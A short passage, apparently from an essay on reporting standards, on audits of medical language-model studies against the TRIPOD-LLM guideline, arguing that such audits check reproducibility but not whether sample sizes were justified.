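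Smaller reviews in other fields found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of their data and prompts. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, only one of eight studies referred to a reporting guideline for language models, and none published its full prompts.

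These audits mainly measure whether others could repeat a study. Suh and colleagues didn't check whether authors justified their sample size, and TRIPOD-LLM has no item that would have prompted that check. So a paper could pass every check in the radiology audit with far too few answers to detect a doubling of the failure rate.
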